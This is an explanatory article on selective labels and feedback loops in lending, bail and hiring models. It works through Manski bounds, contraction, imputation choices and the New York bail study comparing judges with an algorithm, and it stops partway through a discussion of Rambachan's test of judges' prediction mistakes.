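# Selective labels and feedback loops in automated and deferred decisions

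## How decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will return to court. They build these models from records of past cases, but the decision made in each case often determined whether there was an outcome to record. A defendant held in jail until trial cannot miss a court date, and an applicant refused a loan has nothing to repay. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. It also arises in neurological prognosis, where treatment decisions determine which patients go on to have an observable recovery outcome, according to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026).

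### The terms, in one loan application

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting as a graduate student for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Human loan officers had approved or refused each application, and the company had repayment records for the approved loans.

The features are the facts a lender records about an applicant, such as income or past borrowing. The decision is the officer's approval or refusal. The label is the recorded outcome that analysts use to train or test a model, here whether the borrower repaid. These labels are selective because they exist only for applications that an officer approved. Officers also notice things that never reach the file, perhaps an applicant's manner or a convincing account of a lost job. These are unrecorded information, which D'Amour calls "intangibles".

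*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two ways to interpret a refused applicant's label. In the first, the label exists for everyone but is hidden for those refused, like a disease in an untested patient. In the second, only approval creates the label, so it is undefined for anyone refused, as with repayment of a loan that was never made. The usual solution is to ask whether the applicant would have repaid if the lender had approved the loan. Statisticians call the answer a potential outcome, and it lets them refer to the repayment rate of all applicants, including those refused.

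A lender that adopts a model can set a deferral policy, which is a rule for which applications the model decides alone and which go to a person. For example, the model might approve anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 90%, refuse anyone below 40%, and send the rest to an officer. To set those cut-offs well, the lender has to know how often the model and the officer would each be wrong on each type of application. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that existing methods for teaching a model when to defer rely on the model's assessment of its own performance. With selective labels, nobody can check that assessment or the human's accuracy on the cases without labels.

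### Wrong evaluation and wrong retraining

Selective labels can mislead the people who test a model and can bias the model when its owner retrains it on them.

Tests are unreliable when the labelled cases are not a representative sample of all cases. Let Y = 1 denote the outcome of interest, X a person's features, and D = 1 a human decision that allows the outcome to be observed. The goal is to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome for a person with features X. As De-Arteaga and colleagues stress, a model trained on the labelled cases instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among people with those features for whom a human had already decided D = 1.

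Missing outcomes matter more when a new system accepts cases that the old one refused. Suppose loan officers approved 700 of 1,000 applications, and a proposed model would approve 600 of those 700 and nobody else. The lender can easily check this stricter model because it has repayment records for all 600 loans the model would make and the 100 it would newly refuse. Now suppose the model would also approve 100 of the 300 applicants whom officers refused. All of them might repay, or none, so the model's count of bad loans is uncertain by 100. D'Amour shows that the uncertainty in such a comparison grows in proportion to the share of cases that a human refused and the model would accept. A lender that wants to use a model to widen access to credit therefore lacks repayment records for the additional applicants it would approve.

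These errors can also mislead regulators. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms for the whole pool of applicants. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. A company could therefore file complete and honest documentation that misstates how well its system performs for the people it turns away.

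Retraining can go wrong because a model's decisions shape the data on which it is next trained, a cycle called a feedback loop. When a lender retrains its model on the loans that the model approved, the data contain no repayment records for the groups it refused, so the new version keeps the old version's assessment of them.

The two harms can occur separately, but together they are harder to notice. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a system that approves people, collects labels for those it approves, and retrains. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In one run, the starting data excluded every member of one group who had a good outcome. The system then refused everyone in that group, 15% of the population, in every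 round. On the labels it had collected, it scored 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that started from representative data. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, it scored 0.660 against the other system's 0.756, so anyone comparing the two on their own records would have chosen the worse one.

In another run, a temporary policy change was enough to produce the same pattern. The starting data were sound, but Chien and colleagues adjusted the approval rule in the first period only. Every later model rejected everyone in the group, and the score on collected labels was 0.790 while the true score was 0.638. These simulations used data built to show the effect, so they establish that it can happen and how hard it can be to detect, but not how often it affects real lenders.

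### A thousand defendants who look alike

In a hypothetical example, a court has records of 1,000 defendants who are identical in every recorded feature, including charge, age and history. The judge can also see whether a defendant has family support in the courtroom, which is not recorded. The judge releases the 600 who have it, and 60 of them (10%) later miss a court date. The judge detains the other 400. If the judge had released them, 160 (40%) would have missed a court date.

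| Group | Defendants | Would miss court if released | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family support, released | 600 | 60 (10%) | 60 missed |
| No family support, detained | 400 | 160 (40%) | No outcome |
| All | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 10% of those released |

An analyst using these records finds a rate of 10%, but the true rate for people with the same recorded features is 22%. A model trained on the records will predict 10% for each of the 1,000 defendants, because those features don't distinguish them. In a test on the 600 released defendants, the model's predicted total of 60 will exactly match the observed total.

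Suppose the court now adopts a deferral policy under which the model releases anyone with a predicted risk below 15% and passes everyone else to the judge. All 1,000 defendants fall below that threshold, so none of their cases reach the judge, the only one who could tell the two kinds of defendant apart. The court expects 100 missed dates but gets 220, compared with 60 under the judge's own decisions.

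### What the data can say without assumptions

Economists encountered this problem long before anyone studied it in algorithms. Heckman (1977) examined women's wages, among other things, in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became an article in *Econometrica* in 1979. An analyst who wants to know what women in general could earn sees wages only for women who have jobs. A regression on those women mixes up what determines wages with what determines working. Having children affects whether a woman works, so it may appear to affect her wage even when it doesn't.

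Heckman treated the missing outcomes as a missing variable. People in the sample differ on average from the population in some unobserved respect, and the size of that difference depends on how likely each person was to be in the sample. An analyst can estimate that likelihood, use it to compute the expected difference, and add the result to the regression as an explanatory variable. The paper's computation assumes that the unobserved influences on selection and on wages jointly follow a normal distribution. If they do not, the correction may be wrong, and the outcomes that could reveal the error are missing.

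Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, asked what remains when an analyst assumes nothing about how the selection came about. The starting point is an identity. Writing D = 1 for release, D = 0 for detention and Y = 1 for a missed court date:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | X)

The records supply every term on the right except the rate among the detained. For the 1,000 defendants, this gives 0.10 × 0.60 + (unknown) × 0.40. If none of the detained would have missed court, the overall rate is 6%. If all of them would have, it is 46%. These figures are bounds on the values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. They are worst-case bounds because the only assumption is that the unknown rate lies between 0 and 1. The true 22% and the misleading 10% both lie within them, so bounds alone cannot show that 10% is wrong.

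The range is 40 percentage points wide because the judge detained 40% of defendants, regardless of how the released defendants behaved. A judge who detained only 5% of similar defendants would leave a range of five points. Leniency, the share of cases that a decision-maker lets through, therefore determines how much can be learned from the records.

Manski applied the bounds to interviews with homeless people in Minneapolis. Piliavin and Sosin had interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. Among the men they found, 33% had left homelessness, while the bounds for all 106 are 20% and 59%. They had also interviewed 31 women and found 14 again, of whom three had a home. That is 21% of the women found, with bounds of 10% and 65% for all 31. The percentage among those found is higher for men, but the bounds overlap so much that the interviews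 cannot establish whether men were more likely to leave homelessness.

Such wide ranges are often hard to act on, but an analyst can narrow them by making further assumptions. If the judge's detained defendants were on average at least as risky as the released ones, the rate among the detained is at least 10% and the overall range narrows to between 10% and 46%. This assumption may well be reasonable for an experienced judge, but it would be false for one who detained people for reasons unrelated to risk, and the analyst cannot tell from the records which kind of judge made the decisions.

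### Ignorability and overlap

Most analysts want a single number, and to get one they usually rely on two conditions. Ignorability, which statisticians also call "missing at random", is the assumption that hidden and observed outcomes have the same distribution among cases with the same recorded features. By Manski's account, researchers almost universally made an assumption of this kind until the early 1970s. Overlap is the condition that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome observed, or P(D = 1 | X) > 0 for every X in the population.

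If both conditions hold, a simple correction is to weight each released defendant by one divided by the chance of release, so that they also stand in for similar defendants whom the judge detained. A kind of defendant whom judges release half the time gets a weight of two. Very small chances of release cause trouble even where overlap strictly holds. If the chance is one in a hundred, a single released person represents a hundred, and one missed court date can noticeably change the estimate.

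Overlap holds for the 1,000 defendants on the recorded features, since anyone with these features had a 60% chance of release. Ignorability fails because released defendants miss court at a rate of 10% and detained defendants would miss at 40%, although their recorded features are the same. Weighting doesn't correct for this difference. Each of the 60 recorded misses gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which gives an estimate of 100 misses among 1,000 defendants, still 10%.

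Recording family support would not narrow the court's bounds. It would remove the objection to ignorability, because within each of the two groups there would be no hidden difference between released and detained people. But the judge released nobody without family support, so the chance of release in that group is zero and overlap fails. The court would know that the 600 people with family support carry a 10% risk but would know nothing about the risk of the 400 without it, so the bounds for all 1,000 people would still be 6% and 46%.

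De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption with selective labels, because people decide most uniformly in the cases they find easiest. Sometimes the law makes the decision uniform. They note that in New Hampshire, defendants may be ineligible for pre-trial release after an arrest for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order. A model can still produce a risk score for such a person by extrapolating from other kinds of defendant.

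A larger dataset of the same kind does not help either. With 600 released defendants, the standard error of the 10% figure is about 1.2 percentage points, and with 60,000 it falls to about 0.12. The estimate becomes very precise but stays at 10%, and the bounds do not change because the judge still detains 40% of defendants. Manski calls this an identification problem, meaning that two different worlds can produce the same records. If 5% of the detained defendants would have missed court, the overall rate is 8%; if 90% would have, it is 42%. More cases decided by the same judge in the same way cannot distinguish these possibilities.

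Dealing with missing outcomes requires either a defensible assumption or outcomes from cases that would normally have none. Reject inference takes the first approach by assigning likely outcomes to refused loan applicants. Contraction and random audits take the second. Contraction starts with the people released by a judge who released more than the others, then removes those with the highest risk scores. Random audits check automated decisions that are randomly selected with a known probability.

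### How a feedback loop starts

So far, the data have been fixed. When a lender updates its decisions using the results of its own loans, a chance run of defaults can lead it to stop lending to similar applicants permanently, because it no longer records the repayments that could correct its estimate of their risk.

Suppose a lender makes loans only to groups whose estimated repayment rate is at least 70%. One group has a true repayment rate of 80%, but it repays only six of its first ten loans. At that true rate, the chance of six or fewer repayments is about 12%. The lender now estimates the group's rate at 60% and stops lending to it. With no new loans, the lender records no new repayments from the group, so the estimate stays at 60% indefinitely.

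A second group truly repays at 60% but by luck repays eight of its first ten loans, so the lender keeps lending. If the next twenty loans perform at the true rate, twelve are repaid, the tally is 20 out of 30, and the estimate drops to 67%. The lender then stops, having lost some money but with an estimate close to the true rate. The court with 1,000 defendants would discover its mistake in the same way, because releasing everyone would let it record 220 missed court dates.

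*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry in models trained on a stream of applicants. Bad outcomes from wrongful approvals correct the model, but wrongful refusals persist because the applicants who could correct it never enter the training data. Across many groups, chance errors therefore don't cancel out. The lender corrects its overestimates of creditworthiness but keeps its underestimates, so it ends up too pessimistic overall even if its initial estimates were right on average.

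The lender has little reason to notice when it refuses someone who would have repaid, because its accounts show bad loans but not the good loans it never made. D'Amour observes that the errors a lender can see mostly hurt the lender, while those it can't see mostly hurt the applicant. The harm compounds for some applicants with no credit history. The lender predicts a low chance of repayment and refuses the loan, so the applicant still has no history. Chien and colleagues estimate that about 26 million American consumers are in this position.

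Selective labels can lead retraining to the wrong model even when the world doesn't change and applicants don't react. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a deliberately extreme example in which every applicant would repay. A single feature x equals −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest, and the model has one adjustable weight θ between 0 and a maximum B. The lender approves an applicant whenever θ times x is at least zero. If the lender could train on everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be 0, and it would approve everyone. But if it starts with any weight above 0, it approves only the applicants with x = +1. All of them repay, which looks like strong evidence that a high x predicts repayment, so retraining pushes the weight up to B. The other 90% are still rejected, although they would all have repaid, and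 the retrained weight is as far from the best one as the model allows.

Larger and more varied populations offer some protection, but smaller groups get less of it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models unprejudiced firms that hire workers one after another and share what they learn. Two groups of workers are equally skilled, but firms must learn separately how to interpret each group's credentials. If early hires happen to make the minority look worse than it is, even its best candidate seldom looks like the best in the pool. Firms then hire from the majority and learn nothing more about the minority, a result Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation. The average loss per hire from such mistakes falls towards zero as hiring continues if the groups are the same size, but if their sizes differ, the expected total loss grows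 roughly in proportion to the number of hires.

There is evidence that this feedback loop also arises when people decide without an algorithm. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models employers who hire more members of a group after a good first experience, which corrects any excess optimism, but hire fewer after a bad one, so their error persists. An experimental labour market supported the model's key predictions. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) examined hiring records from a large American retailer. Good and bad experiences both influenced the race of the people a manager hired next, but early bad experiences with black workers were followed by particularly large and lasting falls in the manager's hiring of black workers.

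## New York City bail: comparing an algorithm with judges

In the hypothetical court of 1,000 defendants, replacing the judge with a model raised missed court dates from 60 to 220 because the judge had useful information that was not recorded. Real judges may not have such useful information. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail records from New York City.

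Police in the United States arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, where the average stay in New York City is about two months. The judge often sets bail, money that defendants must post to be released and may lose if they don't return to court. New York law requires judges to consider only flight risk, the chance that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The decision therefore depends on a prediction, which an algorithm can also make from the defendant's file.

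The records covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict each defendant's probability of failing to appear in court. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs were facts available to the judge, such as the current charge and past record, but not race. The model could learn only from released defendants, and the researchers tested it on cases kept out of training. Its AUC was 0.707, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

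In the New York results, the researchers use "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear. A reported reduction in crime means fewer missed court dates unless they name another offence.

### The riskiest 1%

The algorithm predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants would fail to appear 62.6% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released 48.5% of this group. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, 62.7% committed other new crimes, and 4.8% committed murder, rape or robbery.

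These outcomes were recorded rather than estimated, and they are evidence against the idea that judges were releasing only the safe members of a group that looked dangerous in the data. The actual failure rate was about six percentage points below the prediction, which could mean that judges had a little useful information or that the algorithm slightly overestimated the risk.

The figures do not prove that the judges predicted badly, however. A judge might recognise that a defendant will probably miss court and still think jail too harsh. That judge's releases alone do not show whether the judge accepted the risk or failed to notice it. Comparing judges who differ in leniency can help, because a stricter judge has to choose which additional people to detain.

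### Contraction, step by step

*The Selective Labels Problem* gave the name "contraction" to a test that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers, and applied it to data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 comparable cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 135 fail to appear. The stricter judge releases 800, and 115 fail to appear. The stricter judge has fewer failures but detains 100 more people, so these totals alone don't show which judge is better at identifying risk.

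To compare the algorithm with the stricter judge, the analyst has to match their release rates. The analyst uses the algorithm to score the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released and marks the 100 with the highest scores for detention. According to the court's records, 40 of those 100 failed to appear. Removing all 100 leaves 800 released defendants, 95 of whom failed to appear.

| Who decides | Released | Failures | Failures as a share of all 1,000 cases |
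|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains 100 more | 800 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 115 | 11.5% |

The last column covers the whole caseload, so detained defendants count as not having failed to appear. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices result in 20 fewer failures to appear than the stricter judge's. Detaining 100 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants at random would prevent 15 failures on average, compared with 20 for the stricter judge's additional detentions and 40 for the algorithm's.

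The algorithm could also reduce the number of people jailed. If the 50 defendants with the highest scores fail at least as often as the next 50, detaining only the 50 highest scorers prevents at least 20 failures. The court would then do at least as well as the stricter judge while releasing 850 people instead of 800.

None of this requires a guess about detained people. Like a lender that checks a stricter model against its own past loans, contraction only considers rules that detain people whom the judge released. Write y = 1 for a failure to appear, m(x) for the score of a defendant with recorded features x, and k for the score at which the rule starts to detain. The failure rate among those the rule releases is then

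E[y | released by the rule] = E[y | released by the lenient judge, m(x) < k]

Everyone on the right-hand side has a recorded outcome. Unrecorded information doesn't bias this figure, because whatever the lenient judge noticed has already affected who is among the 900.

But contraction cannot test a rule that releases any of the 100 people the lenient judge detained. Suppose an algorithm working alone would also release 800 defendants, but 60 of them come from those 100. Anywhere from none to all 60 might fail to appear, so the failure rate could vary by six percentage points, when the advantage over the stricter judge was only two. The 9.5% in the table therefore applies to a lenient judge whose releases the algorithm can overrule, and is little guide to how an algorithm would perform if it decided by itself.

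The example is also too small to be convincing. With 1,000 cases per judge, the difference of 20 failures has a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance. Pooling cases from many judges with similar leniency reduces this problem, if the judges are comparable.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction "heuristic". It instead uses judge assignment as an instrument, meaning that the assignment affects whether a defendant is released but does not influence the outcome in any other way. Both approaches require judge assignment to be unrelated to defendants' risk.

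### Whom the stricter judges detained

Kleinberg and colleagues divided New York's judges into five groups by leniency. Because the groups heard similar cases, the researchers could compare how many people each group detained at each level of predicted risk and see how risky the stricter judges' additional detainees were. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did, a slightly stricter group would detain the same people as the most lenient group, plus the riskiest of those remaining.

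The second most lenient group of judges detained more defendants than the most lenient group, and could have made all the additional detentions by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only 33.2% of the additional detentions came from that 12.0%, and the rest were of people with lower predicted risk. The researchers found similar patterns among stricter judges. A high tolerance for risk might explain why a judge releases high-risk defendants, but it doesn't explain why a stricter judge releases them and detains lower-risk people.

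The stricter judges might still have had good reasons that were missing from the file. To test this, the researchers compared the stricter judges' results with those they could have achieved by starting from the most lenient group's decisions and detaining additional people in order of predicted risk.

| Additional detentions | Increase in the jailing rate | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
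| Chosen by the stricter judges | 13.0 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Chosen by the algorithm, for the same reduction in failures | 6.3 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Chosen by the algorithm, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 percentage points | 32.9% |

The algorithm could have matched the stricter judges' results with fewer than half of their additional detentions. This is the study's best evidence that an algorithm could improve on some judges, because it relies on the recorded behaviour of people whom lenient judges released. It supports jailing fewer people than the stricter judges do, but cannot show whether a court could safely jail fewer than its most lenient judges do.

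### Are the judges comparable?

The comparison would be unfair if lenient judges heard easier cases. In New York, cases mostly go to whichever judge is working in the courtroom at the time. Kleinberg and colleagues treated this as near-random assignment. To check it, they compared cases from the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and calendar year, and found no apparent correlation between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics.

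This check cannot rule out differences in unrecorded characteristics. For such differences to explain the results, riskier defendants would have to go to particular judges while charges, ages and criminal records stayed balanced across judges. That seems unlikely when the court's work schedule largely determines which judge a defendant sees.

Judges may also differ in skill. A lenient judge might be unusually good at recognising the few people who really should be in jail, in which case some of the improvement credited to the algorithm would belong to that judge. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assume that judges are equally able to use unrecorded information. Let z be the part of a defendant's risk that the judge can see but the data do not contain. Among defendants with recorded features x, let z̄₁(x, l) be the average of z among those the first judge would release at a release rate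 of l, and z̄₂(x, l) the same average for the second judge. The assumption is

z̄₁(x, l) = z̄₂(x, l) for every x and l

Under this assumption, two judges who release the same share of similar-looking defendants release equally risky groups. A weaker version requires this only at the judges' actual release rates.

Suppose this is wrong in the invented example, and the stricter judge, if asked to release 900 people, would choose a group with 145 failures instead of 135. Contraction still correctly measures the lenient judge's releases after the algorithm's changes, whatever that judge's skill. But if the algorithm again prevents 40 failures, this time in the stricter judge's group, 105 remain. The gain over the stricter judge's actual 115 falls from 20 failures to 10, and it would disappear if the group of 900 had 155.

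Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence that the most lenient judges had no special ability to screen out bad risks. They also tested whether judges' unrecorded information was useful at all. They trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decision from the recorded features, then released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. If real judges notice important things in the courtroom, they should do better than this "predicted judge", which uses only what is in the file, but the predicted judge did much better than they did.

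The same experiment would have the opposite result in the hypothetical court where family support mattered. All 1,000 defendants look alike in its records, so a model of the judge could only pick 600 at random to release. About 132 of them would miss court, compared with 60 under the judge. New York's judges do not appear to have had a comparable advantage.

The researchers conclude that unrecorded influences, perhaps a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, added noise instead of useful information. But a model of judges' decisions averages over many hearings, which removes both the noise and any real insight, so its success shows only that the noise did more harm than the insight did good. Some judges could still have valuable information in some cases.

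*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) used New York bail data to estimate what would happen if stricter judges had to match the release rate of the most lenient tenth. One version of the calculation required a measure of how closely judges' assessments agree. From separate data in which several judges ruled on the same case, the paper derived a correlation of 0.989 between a typical judge and one from the most lenient tenth. If New York's bail judges agreed that closely, lenient judges could hardly be much better than others at recognising risk. But the figure comes from a different setting, and New York's own records cannot confirm it because a bail hearing normally has one judge.

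### Re-ranking every defendant

Under contraction, everyone the lenient judge detained stays in jail. If a court instead used the algorithm to rank all its defendants, it would jail some people whom judges had released and release some whom judges had jailed. To estimate the effect, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in (impute) the missing outcomes for detained defendants, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded features.

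The researchers divided the data into three sets: one to train the algorithm, one to impute the missing outcomes, and one for testing. Separating the first two kept the algorithm from gaining an advantage by training on the same cases used to impute outcomes. The separation did not address hidden differences between released and detained defendants.

In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no change in the crime rate. Kleinberg and colleagues present these as two points on a range of possible trade-offs, since a court might prefer some reduction in both.

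Both figures assume ignorability, the condition that released and detained defendants with the same recorded features are equally risky. Suppose a court following the new ranking jails 50 people whom a judge released and releases 50 whom the judge jailed. If 40% of the first 50 failed to appear, jailing them prevents 20 failures. If 10% of released people who resemble the second 50 failed to appear, the simulation adds five failures, for a net reduction of 15. But the judge may have jailed the second 50 for a good reason that is missing from the file. If 25% of them would fail to appear, the net reduction is about eight, and at 40% there is none.

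The researchers recalculated the gains under pessimistic assumptions about what judges could see. In their worst case, the reduction in crime fell from 24.7% to 14.4%, and the reduction in jailing fell from 41.9% to 18.5%. The reduction in jailing fell proportionally more, which makes sense because jailing fewer people depends heavily on releasing people whose outcomes are unknown.

This worst case is milder than Manski's worst-case bounds, which allow that every detained defendant would have failed to appear. In that case, swapping a released defendant for a detained one could never reduce failures, so no new ranking could improve on the judges at the same jailing rate. The 14.4% figure therefore depends on assuming some limit to how much riskier the detained defendants were. The evidence that judges' unrecorded information was mostly noise makes such a limit plausible, but the re-ranking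 results are still less secure than those from contraction.

Even the larger figures describe what would happen if a court followed the algorithm's ranking every time. Kleinberg and colleagues expected judges to use the scores as advice, which judges might not follow. The researchers say they did not intend the figures as a proposal for algorithms to make the decisions.

### Five ways to fill in the missing outcomes

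The choice of imputation method also matters when a developer trains a model. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tested this in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, using 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. Nearly every defendant in the records has a label, but the label means little for those in jail. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail have a recorded failure to appear, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. An analyst who took these labels at face value could wrongly conclude that this group was the most reliable in the state.

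Steging and Zbiegień trained logistic regression, random forest, and XGBoost models, each with five different treatments of the labels that detention had affected. XGBoost uses boosted trees like those in the New York study.

| Treatment of detained defendants | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, which is nearly always "appeared" | They would have appeared if released |
| Label them all "failed to appear" | None of them would have appeared |
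| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all cases |
| Leave them out and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The records contain everything that affects who gets bail, and everyone had some chance of it |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | Defendants with similar records carry similar risk |

The last treatment is closest to the imputation in the New York simulation, but the algorithm itself learned only from released defendants, as in the third treatment.

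The choice of treatment affected the models' predictions more than the type of model did. Keeping the recorded labels, labelling everyone a failure and copying labels from similar defendants each produced a clearly different distribution of predicted risk. The treatment also affected which features were most important in the XGBoost model. The main offence and the type of lawyer were always in the top three, but only nine features were in the top 15 under all five treatments.

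Weighting gave almost the same results as leaving out detained defendants. Neither method corrects for unrecorded information, so the similarity does not show that leaving them out is safe.

Test scores did little to help choose a treatment. Steging and Zbiegień used the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning no better than chance. On defendants with reliable outcomes, all 15 combinations of model and treatment scored between 9.79 and 11.45, so the predictions were about equally weak under every assumption about the people in jail. On the other defendants, the models trained on the recorded labels scored highest, but only because the test used those same doubtful labels as the correct answers.

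The size of the effect may differ in a working system. The researchers trained on sets in which half the defendants had failed to appear, although the share in the records was about 3.8%, so the predicted probabilities can be used to compare treatments but not to estimate anyone's actual risk. They also left out the bail amount and the magistrate's identity. If magistrates in the same county heard comparable cases, knowing the magistrate's identity could allow someone to compare the five versions by contraction. The scores would still depend on guesses about detained people, but the test would use the real outcomes of people whom lenient magistrates released.

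The New York study used imputed outcomes only to evaluate a policy, but imputed labels in training data can affect how a court treats later defendants. If a developer labels every detained defendant a failure, a new model learns to count past detention decisions as proof of risk. Courts that follow its predictions will detain similar people, and the developer can label them as failures too. Steging and Zbiegień warn of this feedback loop. They also point out that a defendant cannot easily challenge an imputed label, because nobody can show what would have happened if the court had released them.

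The records do not always make clear which defendants count as detained by the judge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes bail as two decisions, in which the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or does not. Roughly a third of people in pretrial detention in the United States cannot pay their bail. Steging and Zbiegień grouped defendants who could not pay with those refused bail, since neither group was free to miss court, but acknowledge that others might classify them differently. A judge who sets $1,000 and expects the defendant to pay has predicted what the defendant can afford as well as the risk of flight. Some apparent errors about flight risk could therefore be errors about what a defendant could afford. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether this might explain their own results and still concluded that judges were mispredicting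 risk.

### What else a judge might care about

An algorithm that predicts only failure to appear may look better than judges because it ignores their other aims. A judge might release someone who is likely to miss a court date to keep a jail place for someone who is likely to be violent. Scoring both decisions only by missed court dates would make the judge seem to have chosen badly.

Kleinberg and colleagues responded by counting other outcomes. Ranking defendants by flight risk alone also reduced every other category of crime they examined, including violent crime, because the defendants at high risk of missing court also tended to be at high risk of committing crimes. When they trained the algorithm to predict violent crime instead, it could cut murders, rapes and robberies by more than half without increasing detention. An algorithm could therefore still have helped a judge who cared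 more about violence than about missed court dates.

They also tested the approach outside New York, using national data on 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Unlike New York, most states ask judges to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear or be arrested again. Judges had again released people whom the algorithm could identify as very risky, and the simulations showed large potential gains.

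Judges may also want to avoid widening racial disparities. Leaving race out of the algorithm does not guarantee this, since other inputs can be correlated with race. In the simulations, however, the researchers found ways to re-rank defendants that simultaneously reduced crime, the jail population and the share of African-American and Hispanic people in jail. Like the headline figures, these results depend on imputed outcomes. If judges' unrecorded information was more accurate for one group than for another, the errors in the imputed outcomes would also differ between groups.

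These replies concern things the researchers could count. Judges may also have released some risky defendants because they had a job to keep or children to look after. New York law did not allow judges to consider such things, so legally those releases may have been mistakes. If a court used the algorithm to prevent them, more of these defendants would be in jail, and the study's figures would not include the harm to their families.

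## Bail judges' errors and overrides: estimates from differences in leniency

Contraction cannot test a rule that would release people whom even the most lenient judge detained. To learn something about those people, researchers have used the near-random assignment of cases in another way. If several judges hear comparable cases, the records of the more lenient ones partly show what the people detained by a stricter judge would have done if released.

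Suppose three judges each hear a large number of comparable cases.

| Judge | Released | Failed to appear, as a share of all cases | Bounds on the failure rate if everyone were released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 8% | 8% to 38% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 10% to 30% |
| Lenient | 90% | 12% | 12% to 22% |

The last column shows Manski's worst-case bounds, calculated from each judge's records alone. Since the cases are comparable, the true rate is the same for all three judges and must lie where all three ranges overlap, between 12% and 22%.

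This also narrows the range for the share of people detained by the strict judge who would have failed to appear if released. From that judge's records alone, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The people the judge released account for 8 percentage points of the total, so the 30% who were detained must account for the other 4 to 14 points. Between 13% and 47% of those detained would therefore have failed to appear.

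### Extending the line to full release

Extrapolating from the three judges gives a single estimate of the failure rate at full release. Each extra tenth of defendants released adds two percentage points of failures, so a straight line through the three judges' results reaches 14%. This assumes that the last tenth, whom even the lenient judge detained, would fail at a rate of 20%, like the two tenths before them.

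The straight-line estimate of 14% may be too low. If judges can recognise risk at all, the people whom a lenient judge still detains should be among the riskiest. If 40% of them would fail to appear, they add 4 percentage points to the 12%, and the true figure is 16%. Both 14% and 16% lie within the bounds, and the three judges' records would be the same either way. A researcher can fit a curve instead of a line, but its shape beyond the most lenient judge is still an assumption.

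The assumption matters less when some judges release nearly everyone. If one judge released 98% of defendants, the outcomes of the other 2% could change the overall rate by at most two percentage points. Extrapolation is therefore safest in courts where the bounds are already narrow.

### Could any preferences justify a judge's choices?

A judge who releases a risky defendant and jails a safer one may have had a reason, such as deliberate leniency towards young people or something reassuring the judge noticed in court. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tested whether any such reason could explain the decisions of individual judges in New York City.

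Without some restrictions, any pattern of bail decisions could come from a judge who makes no errors in predicting risk. The decisions could reflect the judge's values if every recorded feature can affect how much the judge minds jailing someone, or perfect private information if the detained defendants' outcomes could be anything. Rambachan therefore assumes that only a few named features, such as race and age, may affect a judge's preferences, and that everything else matters only as a clue to risk. The records of more lenient judges then limit how risky the detained defendants could have been.

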